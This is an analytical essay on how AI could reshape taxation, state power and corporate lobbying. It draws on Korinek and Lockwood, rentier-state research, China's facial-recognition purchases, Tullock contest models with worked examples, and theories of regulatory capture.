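American governments at all levels now raise about 25 percent of GDP in tax. If labour's share fell to 30 percent, raising that much from wages alone would require an 87 percent tax on them. With a labour share of 50 percent, taxes on work could in principle still raise the full amount. The fiscal version of the argument therefore depends on a much larger fall than any so far. Korinek and Lockwood also note that AI might increase output so much that total wages rise even as labour's share shrinks.

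### What governments could tax instead

Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting towards taxes on consumption as labour's share of income falls. They show that a constant consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on wages plus a one-off tax of τ/(1 + τ) on existing wealth, so a 25 percent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on both. People who live off AI shares would pay the consumption tax whenever they spent their money. The rate would have to be about 37.5 percent to replace all existing US taxes.

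A government could apply such a tax directly to AI services by taxing the *tokens* that consumers buy, which are the short pieces of words AI companies use to measure text. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt tokens that businesses use in production, and would mostly avoid taxing chips and robots at this stage because that would discourage investment. Where possible, they would heavily tax rents, the earnings beyond what a firm needs to justify an investment, since the firm would still invest after paying the tax. In a more distant future, AI systems might own much of the capital and use its output for purposes that benefit no human consumer. In the paper's simplest model, the suggested tax on that capital is then about 4 percent a year, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future.

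Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Anthropic had no input into the paper. The paper's advice against taxing computing power would suit AI companies, but its advice on rents would not.

Carvalho is less hopeful about consumption taxes because they fall most heavily on the poor and would raise little if mass unemployment left people with little to spend. Korinek and Lockwood answer the first objection by pairing the tax with an equal payment to everyone, which leaves low spenders better off. The second objection is harder to answer, because if most people lived on government payments, a tax on their spending would largely recover the government's own money, and net revenue would come from the owners of capital.

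The choice of tax also determines whom the government depends on. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that if a state becomes the main distributor of AI's profits, it gains economic power over its citizens as they lose theirs over it. A public investment fund that owned AI shares would pay out most when wages did worst, but it would also give the government a reason to protect AI companies' profits. Giving shares to individuals, an idea known as universal basic capital, would provide them with an income that did not depend on the government's next budget.

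Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that tax systems have adapted to large economic changes before. Governments introduced modern income taxes in the early twentieth century and adopted value added taxes in the second half, though they sometimes acted late. Delay could matter more with AI if the companies that would pay the new taxes grew more influential in the meantime.

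### Taxing companies that can move

An AI company can avoid tax without moving any engineers. In Carvalho's example, the company places its intellectual property in a tax haven and charges its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it, so little profit appears in the countries where its customers live. Governments that compete for such companies may drive down one another's tax rates. Korinek and Lockwood's main model has a single economy, so it does not include this problem.

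Some parts of the AI business are easier to tax than others. A company cannot move a data centre once it is built, but it may build the next one elsewhere if the government taxes the first heavily. Customers rarely move to avoid a sales tax, and a value added tax on AI subscriptions applies no matter where the supplier has its headquarters. But customers usually bear most of that tax, and it captures little of the company's profit.

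A foreign government also has to consider how Washington might respond. Canada introduced a 3 percent tax on the revenue of large digital companies, many of them American. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. The same month, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from central parts of a global minimum tax meant to limit tax competition. In both cases the companies benefited from their home government's bargaining power.

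Ireland shows how relying on a few corporate taxpayers can affect a government's decisions. In 2023 ten companies paid just over half of its corporation tax, which made up about 27 percent of all its tax revenue, so they paid roughly a seventh of the total. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to recover up to €13 billion in tax from Apple, the Irish government fought the order in court alongside the company. It lost in 2024 and had to accept the money. The government said it was defending the integrity of its tax system, but few governments without such taxpayers would go to court to refuse tax revenue.

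This supports the step about firms, at least for tax policy, but gives little support to the claim that citizens then lose control, because Ireland still has competitive elections and still gets most of its revenue from taxes on its people's earnings and spending.

### The comparison with oil states

*Gradual Disempowerment* compares a state funded by AI revenue to a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a few sources, such as oil, and so depends little on taxing its citizens. According to rentier state theory, people who pay little tax demand less of their government, and the government can also use its income to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

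The political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 states from 1971 to 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). States that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. He found signs that low taxes, high public spending and spending on security forces all contributed.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this kind of evidence in 2011. Comparing countries can mislead, because a country may have been authoritarian before it produced any oil, as Saudi Arabia was. They instead followed countries over time, with some records going back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil, gas or minerals. They found no such pattern, and some of their results linked greater reliance to more democracy.

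Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that governments received little of the oil money until the 1970s, when many of them took over the industry from foreign companies. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely after that change. Together, the studies suggest that oil revenue does more to help authoritarian governments survive than to turn democracies into dictatorships.

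Norway fits that reading. It had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913, long before it found its first large oil field in 1969. It can tax oil profits at 78 percent because the oil cannot move, and it saves most of the proceeds in a public fund. The leading AI companies are mainly in the United States and China, so AI revenue in the West would also go to a country with long-established elections.

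But Norwegians kept their jobs. The fund pays for only about a quarter of the government's budget, and taxes on the rest of the economy provide most of the remainder. AI could bring in revenue and, unlike North Sea oil, make workers less valuable.

Qatar is closer to that situation. The government doesn't need most citizens' taxes, and foreigners do nearly all the private-sector work. It gives citizens public jobs and generous benefits but little political power. Citizens elected two-thirds of an advisory council in 2021, but a 2024 referendum abolished those elections. The economy badly needs the foreign workers, but they have even less say because the government can send them home. Citizens of a country whose wealth came from AI might likewise live comfortably without much influence. Qatar was never a democracy, though, so its example is weak evidence of whether voters elsewhere would give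 up the power they have.

### Police and soldiers who can refuse

A government also needs people to enforce its decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that police and soldiers limit what a government can do, because they can refuse orders and their families live among the population. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu against protesters, and his government fell within days. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would need the consent of far fewer people.

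Some of the power to refuse government orders might pass from soldiers and other state employees to AI suppliers. Anthropic limited how Claude could be used, much as a reluctant officer might have refused some orders, and the Pentagon responded by replacing Claude within months. A government cannot replace an army that quickly, so one company's refusal is a weak substitute for the refusal of thousands of soldiers unless every other supplier refuses the same thing.

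Evidence on how AI affects protest comes from a study of China that predates current AI models. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. They found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

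Measuring whether the purchases reduced protest was harder, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest. The researchers therefore looked at weather that makes people more likely to gather outdoors, and found that it led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. This is good evidence that the purchases helped to suppress protest, though areas that bought cameras may also have changed their policing in other ways.

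The suppliers also gained, producing about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning a facial-recognition contract than they had before. Some of this software was for commercial customers, and the suppliers also became more likely to export. The state and its suppliers thus strengthened each other, but the study contains no evidence that the suppliers gained power over the state.

Carvalho notes that the same researchers later found that China was exporting the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. Chinese rules in force since June 2025 restrict how businesses may use facial recognition but still allow cameras in public places where public security requires them. SenseTime, one of the best-known suppliers, earned most of its revenue from generative AI by 2024, so surveillance contracts did not tie it permanently to that market. The contracts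 in the study end in 2019, so the study does not show whether newer AI models have made policing more effective.

### States that become too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues use the idea of the narrow corridor to describe two dangers, one of which is this kind of surveillance. AI could produce a "despotic Leviathan", a state that monitors its people and enforces its rules so thoroughly that the people can no longer restrain it. It could also produce an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses legitimacy because private groups with powerful AI can do more than it can.

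Bullock and colleagues trace both dangers through three levels of government. Software may take over individual decisions that now rest on an official's judgement. Whole agencies may come to consist of systems that a few people design and maintain. And AI may change how voters' wishes reach those in power, for instance if AI-written messages drown out genuine ones. A caseworker who can make an exception for a sick claimant limits the state's power, but the same discretion lets a dishonest caseworker take bribes, so removing it could make the state both fairer and more dangerous. Bullock and colleagues want technical protections for privacy, human oversight of agencies, and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions.

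Carvalho describes a scenario in which the US government and a few AI companies grow stronger together. Competition with China and the need for economic growth lead the government to exempt the companies from ordinary rules, finance them and protect their secrets. The companies then buy up suppliers and customers, and raise prices once other firms depend on their models. He calls the result an "AI complex", in which the boundary between government and industry disappears. The same companies could put pressure on foreign governments by withdrawing AI that has come to do much of those countries' work.

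Much of this depends on whether leading AI companies have a lasting advantage that rivals cannot copy (a "moat"). Carvalho, writing soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model in January 2025, accepted that cheap AI would greatly reduce the companies' power. Open models have since stayed within months of the best closed ones, and the Pentagon found several companies willing to replace Anthropic. Carvalho's most extreme scenario also requires the leading companies to act together, which they did not do in that dispute.

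His claim about workers does not depend on a moat, because cheap AI would also replace workers. He adds that automation could remove transactions from the tax system. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, its wages and much of what it buys. If it used the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its household, the government would have few sales or wages to tax. The government could still tax the factory or the land, but it would first have to value them, which is harder than taxing a sale at a known price.

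Carvalho presents all this as an unlikely worst case. He proposes using competition law to limit political as well as economic power, and choosing some legislators by lot. He also wants democracies other than the United States to build their own AI systems, partly so they have a domestic industry to tax.

### Votes without economic weight

Governments already serve many people whose work they do not need. Retired people pay little tax on wages and rarely serve in armies, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Carvalho himself reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30 to 13 percent between 1967 and 2000, and attributes the whole decline to higher Social Security benefits. He doubts that the system is affordable, but he doubts that any government could end it. Retired people vote in large numbers, and their votes count as much as workers' votes.

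Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* can reply that pensioners once worked, and that the workers who pay for them have parents and expect to retire themselves. If hardly anyone worked, the population would have no such allies. *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that elections are an explicit check on government but suggests that a state's practical dependence on its people may matter even more. This is plausible for the origins of democracy but less convincing for countries where politicians already lose their jobs when they lose elections, whatever voters contribute to the economy.

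Courts can also protect people who have no economic power, but only if someone carries out the courts' orders. In an automated agency, a ruling has no effect until whoever controls the software changes it. If a contractor controls the software, the government needs the contractor's cooperation to comply with the ruling.

Protest varies more, because a strike works only if employers need the strikers, while other protests win support from voters or embarrass officials. In April 1977 disabled Americans, many of whom could not find employers willing to hire them, occupied a federal building in San Francisco for nearly four weeks to demand anti-discrimination rules that the government had delayed for years. The responsible cabinet secretary signed the rules while they were still inside. But the protesters relied on journalists to report the occupation and on officials who chose not to clear the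 building by force. Citizens who lose their economic importance can still defend their position through elections and protest if they act before the government has automated its police.

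## How each scenario changes what firms gain from political influence

When citizens organise against a technology firm's demands, the two sides compete to influence the same government decision, and each must judge how much effort the decision is worth. Economists often study such contests with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. The model helps compare a state that buys its core functions from a firm with a state that AI has overloaded. The numbers in the worked examples are invented to show how the model behaves and are not estimates about real companies.

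### Tullock's contest

Suppose that a firm and a group of opponents disagree about a proposed rule. The firm spends x on influence and its opponents spend y. The money works like lottery tickets, so the firm wins with probability

x / (x + y)

Each side's stake is the difference to it between winning and losing, S₁ for the firm and S₂ for its opponents. Neither side gets its money back. The firm therefore chooses x to make S₁x/(x + y) − x as large as possible, and its opponents choose y to do the same with S₂y/(x + y) − y. Each side stops when one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit to what it expects to win:

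S₁y/(x + y)² = 1 and S₂x/(x + y)² = 1

It follows that S₁y = S₂x, so the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. Substituting this back gives

x = S₁²S₂/(S₁ + S₂)² and y = S₁S₂²/(S₁ + S₂)²

and the firm wins with probability S₁/(S₁ + S₂). With stakes of 100 and 25, the firm spends 16, its opponents spend 4, and the firm has an 80 percent chance.

The chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the stakes, while the amounts spent also depend on how large the stakes are. Doubling both stakes doubles the spending but does not change the odds.

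Influence can also cost one side less than the other. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026) solve the contest for any number of players with different costs in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*. In their solution, the odds depend on each side's stake divided by its cost per unit of influence. If the firm can get the same influence for half the money, it has the same odds as a firm with twice the stake, but its spending falls from 16 to 9.9. A firm's political spending can therefore fall while its influence grows.

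If AI halved the cost of lobbying for everyone, each side's odds of winning would not change. Both sides would spend as much as before and produce twice as many letters, reports and draft amendments for officials to read.

### When the state buys from the firm

If the state buys tax assessment and benefit decisions from the firm, politics affects the firm's contracts as well as the rules it must follow, and its stake might double to 200. The firm would then spend about 19.8, and its chance of winning would rise to about 89 percent. Its opponents would cut their spending from 4 to about 2.5, because a contest they will probably lose is worth less effort. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) describes the same reaction in a more general model, where a side that is already losing tends to give up when the other side's stake rises.

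The result assumes that the opponents' stake stays at 25, which is questionable because people have more reason to care about the rules for a company once it assesses their taxes. If their stake also doubled, to 50, the firm would spend 32, its opponents would spend 8, and the firm's chance of success would return to 80 percent. Contracting out raises that chance only if the firm's stake grows faster than its opponents' stake. This is likely when one supplier receives the gain and millions of taxpayers share the cost, because each taxpayer has little reason to pay for a campaign.

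How much a larger stake improves a firm's chance of winning also depends on how much influence extra spending buys. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues consider contests in which each extra unit of spending adds less influence than the one before. If a side's influence grows with the square root of its spending, the firm starts with a 67 percent chance of winning, and doubling its stake raises this to 74 percent.

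When the state automates in-house, firms have less to gain from contracts because the state runs its own systems. But a state that has become better at enforcement can make companies comply with its rules, so each rule matters more to the companies it covers. Firms would then lobby less over who gets contracts and more over the content of the law.

Under private replacement, the firm needs permission to serve the public, and its stake is the market it hopes to enter. Its opponents are often well organised because the firm threatens their livelihoods. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the industries that could lobby an AI regulator to slow the technology down. If each side had a stake of 100, each would spend 25 and the firm would win only half the time.

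### When AI overloads the state

Suppose instead that an overloaded agency can enforce a rule only half the time. This halves what the firm gains by defeating the rule and what its opponents gain by securing it, to 50 and 12.5. Because the rule may have no effect, neither side puts much effort into the contest. The firm spends 8, its opponents spend 2, and the firm's chance of winning is still 80 percent.

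One side's stake can fall without the other's. Inspectors can find a large company with a known address more easily than a small company or one abroad. If the large company still expects to comply in full, while its opponents think the rule will fail against everyone else, the company's stake might be 100 and its opponents' 12.5. The company then spends 9.9 and wins 89 percent of the time.

An overloaded state may also choose blunt rules over detailed ones. Checking whether an AI system treats benefit claimants fairly takes experts and access to records, while checking whether a company has broken a moratorium on new data centres takes only a site visit. Blunt rules therefore appeal to a government short of inspectors, but they cost companies more. If a ban tripled the original stakes to 300 and 75, the firm would spend 48, six times what it spent against the half-enforced rule.

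| | Firm's stake | Opponents' stake | Firm spends | Opponents spend | Firm's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 25 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| State buys core functions from the firm | 200 | 25 | 19.8 | 2.5 | 89% |
| The same, and opponents' stake also doubles | 200 | 50 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Rules bind half the time | 50 | 12.5 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| State turns to a ban | 300 | 75 | 48 | 12 | 80% |
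| Influence costs the firm half as much | 100 | 25 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 89% |

Overload can also produce the situation in the last row, because officials who are short of time and knowledge welcome help from outside.

### Free help for busy officials

Lobbyists spend most of their time with politicians who already agree with them, which is odd if they are trying to change minds or buy votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain it by the shortage of time in a legislator's office. A legislator cares about several issues, and progress on any of them takes research, drafting and negotiation. A lobbyist who supplies the analysis for one bill reduces the work the office has to do on it, so the legislator does more to advance that bill without having changed any opinion. Hall and Deardorff describe this as moving the legislator's budget line.

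On this theory, the help is worth more when the office is busier. If AI-written letters take up half the staff's week, a ready-made bill from a company spares them drafting work they no longer have time to do. Politicians may also seek out such help. In the model in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019), policymakers with limited resources sometimes act to attract support from lobbyists.

The best evidence comes from American state legislatures. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) writes pro-business "model bills" for state lawmakers to introduce. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, found that lawmakers relied on these bills more when they lacked the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, compared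 nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They estimate that legislators drew on the proposals for 10,370 bills and enacted 1,573 of them. Some of those legislatures would have passed similar laws anyway, so the figures are a better measure of copying than of influence.

The theory also implies limits on what firms can gain. A company gains nothing from offering a subsidy if it has no allies to receive it, and other groups offer subsidies too. Hall and Deardorff point out that think tanks and public-interest groups with little money to donate still get plenty of access to legislators. With AI, though, companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers turn to the firms they want to regulate. This short commentary offers no data, but it describes what Hall and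 Deardorff's theory would predict.

Agencies can be as short of time as legislatures. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make it easier for large investors to nominate company directors. A business group sued, and a court threw out the resulting rule because the SEC had not properly analysed its costs and benefits. The SEC could have done the analysis and tried again. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, the economist Luigi Zingales (2017) recalls asking the SEC's chair in 2011 when she would do so, and offering to do the analysis for free. She answered that the agency had many other things to do. Zingales took this as a polite admission of defeat. But it may also have been true, and if an agency has enough other work, one lawsuit can remove a rule for years even if the agency hasn't given up on it.

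### Evading and leaving

In Tullock's contest, a firm that dislikes a rule can only fight it. The economist Albert Hirschman called trying to change an organisation from within *voice* and leaving it *exit*. Lobbying is a form of voice, while moving data centres or a legal headquarters to another country is a form of exit. In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), he noted that Montesquieu and Adam Smith had welcomed movable wealth in the eighteenth century because it restrained arbitrary rulers. He thought that by his own time, capital flight was making it harder for governments to carry out reforms.

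A firm that can leave never has more at stake in a rule than the cost of moving. If a rule would cost the firm 100 but moving would cost 30, it will not spend more than 30 to defeat the rule. Low moving costs therefore reduce lobbying, but they can also increase the firm's structural power.

Evasion has a similar effect on lobbying. In the model in *Bribes, Lobbying, and Development* (Harstad and Svensson, 2011), a firm facing a rule can comply, bribe an official to overlook the breach, or lobby to relax the rule. Firms in poor countries tend to bribe, then switch to lobbying once the country is developed enough. An advantage of lobbying, according to an earlier version of the paper, is that a changed rule lasts, whereas an official who has taken one bribe can ask for another. According to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, firms keep bribing for longer if the government makes non-compliance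 cheap. An overloaded state does this unintentionally, so AI could push some firms from lobbying back to evasion. They might not need to bribe anyone. Zingales reports that DuPont put off liability for polluting the water near its West Virginia plant for more than 30 years by keeping information secret.

The largest AI companies are less likely to take this route. Using survey data, *Strong Firms Lobby, Weak Firms Bribe* (Bennedsen, Feldmann and Lassen, 2009) found that larger and older firms, and those with fewer competitors, had more political influence and paid bribes less often. Overload should therefore reduce lobbying most among small developers, so that large ones account for more of the lobbying that remains.

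### Rivals, free riders and public anger

Technology firms often want different things. An AI company that wants to train on news articles for free faces publishers who could lose as much as it could gain. If each side has 100 at stake, each spends 25. An industry can therefore spend heavily because it faces a strong opponent, and its chance of winning may be quite low.

When two industries fight over a law, there may still be no one lobbying for the public. Suppose that AI companies and publishers each have a stake of 100 in their own version of a copyright law, and a readers' group has a stake of 25 in a third version. Under Díaz-García and colleagues' formula, the readers' group spends nothing unless its stake exceeds 50. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues cite a study by Hillman and Riley that uses this effect to explain why so few people lobby over policies they have an interest in. When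 a new contestant does take part, total spending rises and everyone else's chance of winning falls, according to *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006).

Firms in the same industry also have a reason to let others do the lobbying. Suppose ten equal companies would share a gain of 100 from a weaker rule. Each weighs its spending against its own gain of 10, so together they spend only about 2, as much as a single firm with a stake of 10 would, and the industry's chance of winning drops from 80 to 29 percent. If one company received half the gain, it would lobby alone, spend about 11 and win two times in three. A trade association can partly solve the problem by charging its members, but concentration solves it more reliably, and only a few companies build the most capable AI models.

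A government contract goes to one firm, so its rivals cannot free-ride on its lobbying. Contracting out should therefore lead each supplier to lobby for itself, often against the others, while general rules give companies reason to lobby together or leave the lobbying to others.

Visible influence can also provoke opposition. If news of the firm's campaign raised its opponents' stake from 25 to 50, the firm would have to spend 22 instead of 16, and its chance of winning would fall to 67 percent. Zingales quotes a Disney lawyer who said in 1998 that a company taking a strong position for either party risks offending about half the public. Some people also protest for reasons the model leaves out. Hirschman at first treated voice as a burden that people take on only to get a result. He later wrote that the 1970 protests over the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings had reminded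 him that people may value taking part for its own sake. Such opponents will put in far more effort than the model predicts.

### Zingales's circle

The contest above happens only once, but a firm that wins may be stronger the next time. Zingales describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that came to rule Florence, in which money buys political power and political power protects and increases the money. Market power contributes by giving a firm both the means to influence politics and more reason to fear politicians who might take its profits away. Small firms in competitive markets have neither the spare profits to lobby nor a large enough share of the benefits to make lobbying worthwhile, according to ProMarket, a blog of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

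A firm that seems likely to last can also gain influence without spending anything, because its implicit promise of a job to a departing official is worth more. In Zingales's example, at the height of the financial crisis an offer from JPMorgan Chase was more credible than one from Citigroup, which seemed at risk of failing.

If each victory raised the firm's stake by half, two victories in a row would raise its chance of winning from 80 percent to 86 and then 90. The gains shrink each time because the chance cannot exceed 100 percent, though by then the opponents may have stopped trying. A new competitor or technology can also break the circle. Zingales gives the example of Blockbuster, whose network of video shops kept competitors out until people could rent films over the internet. AI companies have so far had trouble keeping a lead, so in 2026 the circle is more a risk than something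 already happening in the industry.

The American Institute for Economic Research objects that Zingales misses the opposite danger, that a government gains control of corporations without formally taking them over. The objection is only partly fair, because he wants a balance between states and firms and warns that too strong a state will take what firms own. But the circle he describes starts with a firm's money, whereas a government's threats, like the Pentagon's against Anthropic, can raise the political stakes even for firms that had stayed out of politics.

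### Why firms spend so little

In Tullock's model, a firm with an equal opponent spends a quarter of its stake. Real companies spend a far smaller share on elections. In 1972 Tullock asked why American campaigns attracted only about $200 million when government decisions affected hundreds of billions. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the puzzle remained three decades later. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. By one estimate, sugar producers' contributions of $192,000 in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If political money earned such returns, every company should want to give more, but 40 percent of the 500 largest American firms had no political action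 committee, the usual means of donating to candidates, and only 4 percent of committees' contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that contributions buy very little. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress, and in three out of four tests the money had no significant effect or appeared to work in the wrong direction. They then examined how often members of the House voted with the US Chamber of Commerce between 1978 and 1994. Members who received more business money voted with the Chamber slightly more often. But when they followed the same members over time, changes in the contributions those members received had no detectable effect on their votes. Party made a difference of more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. Most campaign money came from individuals, who gave about $115 each on average.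 The researchers compare such giving to charity, which people do because they care about the cause and can afford it. Consistent with this, an earlier version of the paper reports that campaign money had not risen as a share of the economy in over a century.

Zingales draws the opposite conclusion from the same small sums. One of his explanations is that business interests need very little money to win because their opponents are so disorganised. Tullock's model can produce this result. If only 1 percent of the value of those defence contracts depended on politics, the contractors' donations would be about 1 percent of their stake. In the model, a firm with a stake of 100 spends about 1 when its opponents' stake is only 1, and it wins 99 percent of the time. Low spending is therefore consistent both with donations having no effect and with a firm nearly always winning.

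Zingales's other explanation is that firms rely on threats they seldom carry out. An official who offends an industry may find that nobody in it will hire him, so officials who expect this avoid giving offence. Zingales remarks that nobody would judge the Mafia's power by the size of its bribes, and he proposes judging companies' power by what they obtain. He asks whether it is a coincidence that Congress extends copyright whenever Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse are about to expire. However, Congress did not extend copyright again, and the first Mickey Mouse films entered the public domain in 2024. Outcomes can also be a misleading measure of influence, because governments sometimes do what a company wants for their own reasons.

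Much of the money spent on political influence also goes to lobbying rather than campaign donations. Hall and Deardorff note that interest groups were spending over a billion dollars a year on lobbying Congress, more than they spent on contributions and independent campaigning combined. Even so, the largest companies spend little on lobbying relative to their revenue. Zingales puts Google's lobbying in 2014 at $16 million, compared with $80 billion in revenue. The free expertise that Hall and Deardorff describe is harder to measure. The votes that Ansolabehere and colleagues studied also predate super PACs, which court rulings made possible in 2010.

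There is solid evidence that ordinary donations rarely change votes on prominent issues, where legislators have to answer to their party and voters. A ban on data centres would be such an issue. The evidence is weaker for a technical clause in a procurement bill that few voters will hear of, and AI suppliers' contracts and exemptions often involve clauses of that kind.

### Predictions that evidence could contradict

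Political spending by AI companies would probably rise in any scenario because the companies are growing. A useful test therefore has to compare firms that depend on government to different degrees, or governments with different amounts of staff and enforcement. It also has to examine where firms direct their efforts. In the United States, federal agencies award the largest contracts, states license most professions, and state legislatures often have few staff. A company facing different restrictions in many states has a reason to seek preemption, a federal law that overrides them. In the European Union, firms would lobby Brussels on general AI rules and national governments on most contracts. Caps on campaign spending in many member states would favour lobbying and expert advice over election spending.

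| Scenario | How much influence firms seek | What kind | At which level (US) | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house automation | Less over contracts, more over rules that now bind | Joint lobbying on legislation | Congress and state legislatures | Firms lobby as hard for contracts as before |
| Contracting out | More | Each supplier for itself: contract terms, exemptions, ties to officials | Federal agencies and the committees that fund them | Firms that sell more to government become no more active in politics |
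| Private replacement | More, against organised professions | Licences and exemptions | States and cities | Firms enter licensed fields without trying to change the licensing rules |
| Overload with weakly enforced rules | Less, especially among small firms | Evasion, delay, relocation | Enforcement agencies | Lobbying against a rule grows as its enforcement declines |
| Overload with bans or moratoria | Much more, in bursts | Election spending, lawsuits, campaigns for preemption | The states that propose bans, then Congress | Firms facing a likely ban spend no more than firms facing ordinary rules |
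| Overload with reliance on firms' expertise | More influence for less money | Draft bills, technical advice, lent staff | Legislatures and agencies with the fewest staff | Well-staffed legislatures copy as much company text as thinly staffed ones |

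## Regulatory capture: what it is and how to recognise it

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. By this definition, a firm that wins a dispute over a rule has not necessarily captured the regulator, because the rule it wanted may also have been best for everyone else.

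Lobbying is only an attempt at influence, and it may fail or do the public no harm. Corruption involves an improper exchange, such as a bribe for a single permit, whereas a captured agency can consist of honest people acting lawfully. An agency that relies on a company's engineers because they know the technology isn't captured, provided it can check what they say and sometimes decides against them. Firms and the public may also want the same law, and a firm's profit from it doesn't show that the public is wrong to want it. The economist Bruce Yandle gives the example of laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays, which were supported by Baptists and by the bootleggers who profited from them.

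### Why regulators might favour an industry

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products and fixed prices. In return, the industry gives politicians votes and money, while each consumer loses too little to organise against the deal. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. But in 1978 Congress began to dismantle the board's controls despite the objections of most large airlines, which is hard to explain if the industry controlled its regulation.

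Sam Peltzman had amended the theory two years earlier to include voters. In his model, a regulator's political support M rises with the industry's profit π and falls with the price p that consumers pay. The regulator chooses the price at which

∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π)(dπ/dp) = 0

Profit is flat around its maximum, so a small cut from the profit-maximising price costs the industry almost nothing but still pleases consumers. A regulator who cares about voters at all will therefore set a lower price than the industry wants. Suppose a product costs 20 to make and consumers buy 100 − p units at price p. A monopoly would charge 60 and earn 1,600. A regulator who gives consumers' gains 40 percent as much weight as profits would set a price of 50. The industry would lose only 100, and consumers would gain 450. The price would still be far above the competitive price of 20, so an industry can have a great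 deal of influence over a regulator who regularly rules against it.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) explained how a regulator could favour an industry even when legislators try to prevent it. In their model, the legislature does not know a firm's costs, but an agency sometimes discovers them. If a service costs either 60 or 100 to provide, a legislature that does not know the true figure must pay 100 to be sure of getting it, so a low-cost firm keeps 40. If the agency discovers that the cost is 60, the firm will pay up to 40 for its silence. But the firm may have to pay indirectly, for example with a future job that is worth only half as much to the official as it costs the firm. The legislature can then outbid the firm by offering the official slightly more than 20 for the evidence. It could also reimburse only the firm's actual costs, so that the firm gains less by hiding them,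 but this gives the firm less reason to be efficient. With AI, the hidden fact might be how dangerous a model is, or how cheaply its developer could make it safer.

Regulators may also favour an industry without being rewarded for it, because they share its outlook. James Kwak, writing about bank regulators in Carpenter and Moss's book, called this *cultural capture*. People tend to side with those they identify with, admire or meet socially, such as former colleagues at an AI laboratory. From outside, cultural capture looks much like honest persuasion. It also fits the definition of capture poorly, because the industry may not have influenced the regulators deliberately.

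### Weak capture, strong capture and proof

Carpenter and Moss call capture *weak* if the industry's influence makes regulation worse but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Capture is *strong* if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Suppose a rule costs society $30 million and would bring benefits worth $100 million. If the industry wins exemptions that reduce the benefits to $50 million, the rule still has a net benefit of $20 million, and capture is weak. If the benefits fall to $20 million, the rule has a net cost of $10 million, and capture is strong. The distinction matters because people often cite capture as a reason to abolish a regulator, even though weak capture is only a reason to reform it.

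Carpenter also proposed a standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture should:

1. state what the public interest required, specifically enough for evidence to contradict it;
2. show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry acted intentionally to cause the move, and that its actions plausibly explain a good part of it.

A missing or weakened rule can also meet this standard. Carpenter calls it *corrosive capture* when an industry uses its influence to weaken regulation rather than to shut out competitors.

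### Licensing, preemption and rules that burden rivals

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Critics suspected him of trying to keep out smaller competitors, a motive that fits Stigler's theory. But Congress created no such agency, so the allegation of capture fails at the second step, a change in policy. Two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. This weakens the suspicion, since a company that wanted licences as a barrier had more reason to seek them once it faced more competition. He may instead have hoped in 2023 that the proposal would head off stricter rules. Internal documents on how OpenAI expected licensing to affect its rivals, or on which capability threshold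 it wanted, could settle what his motive was.

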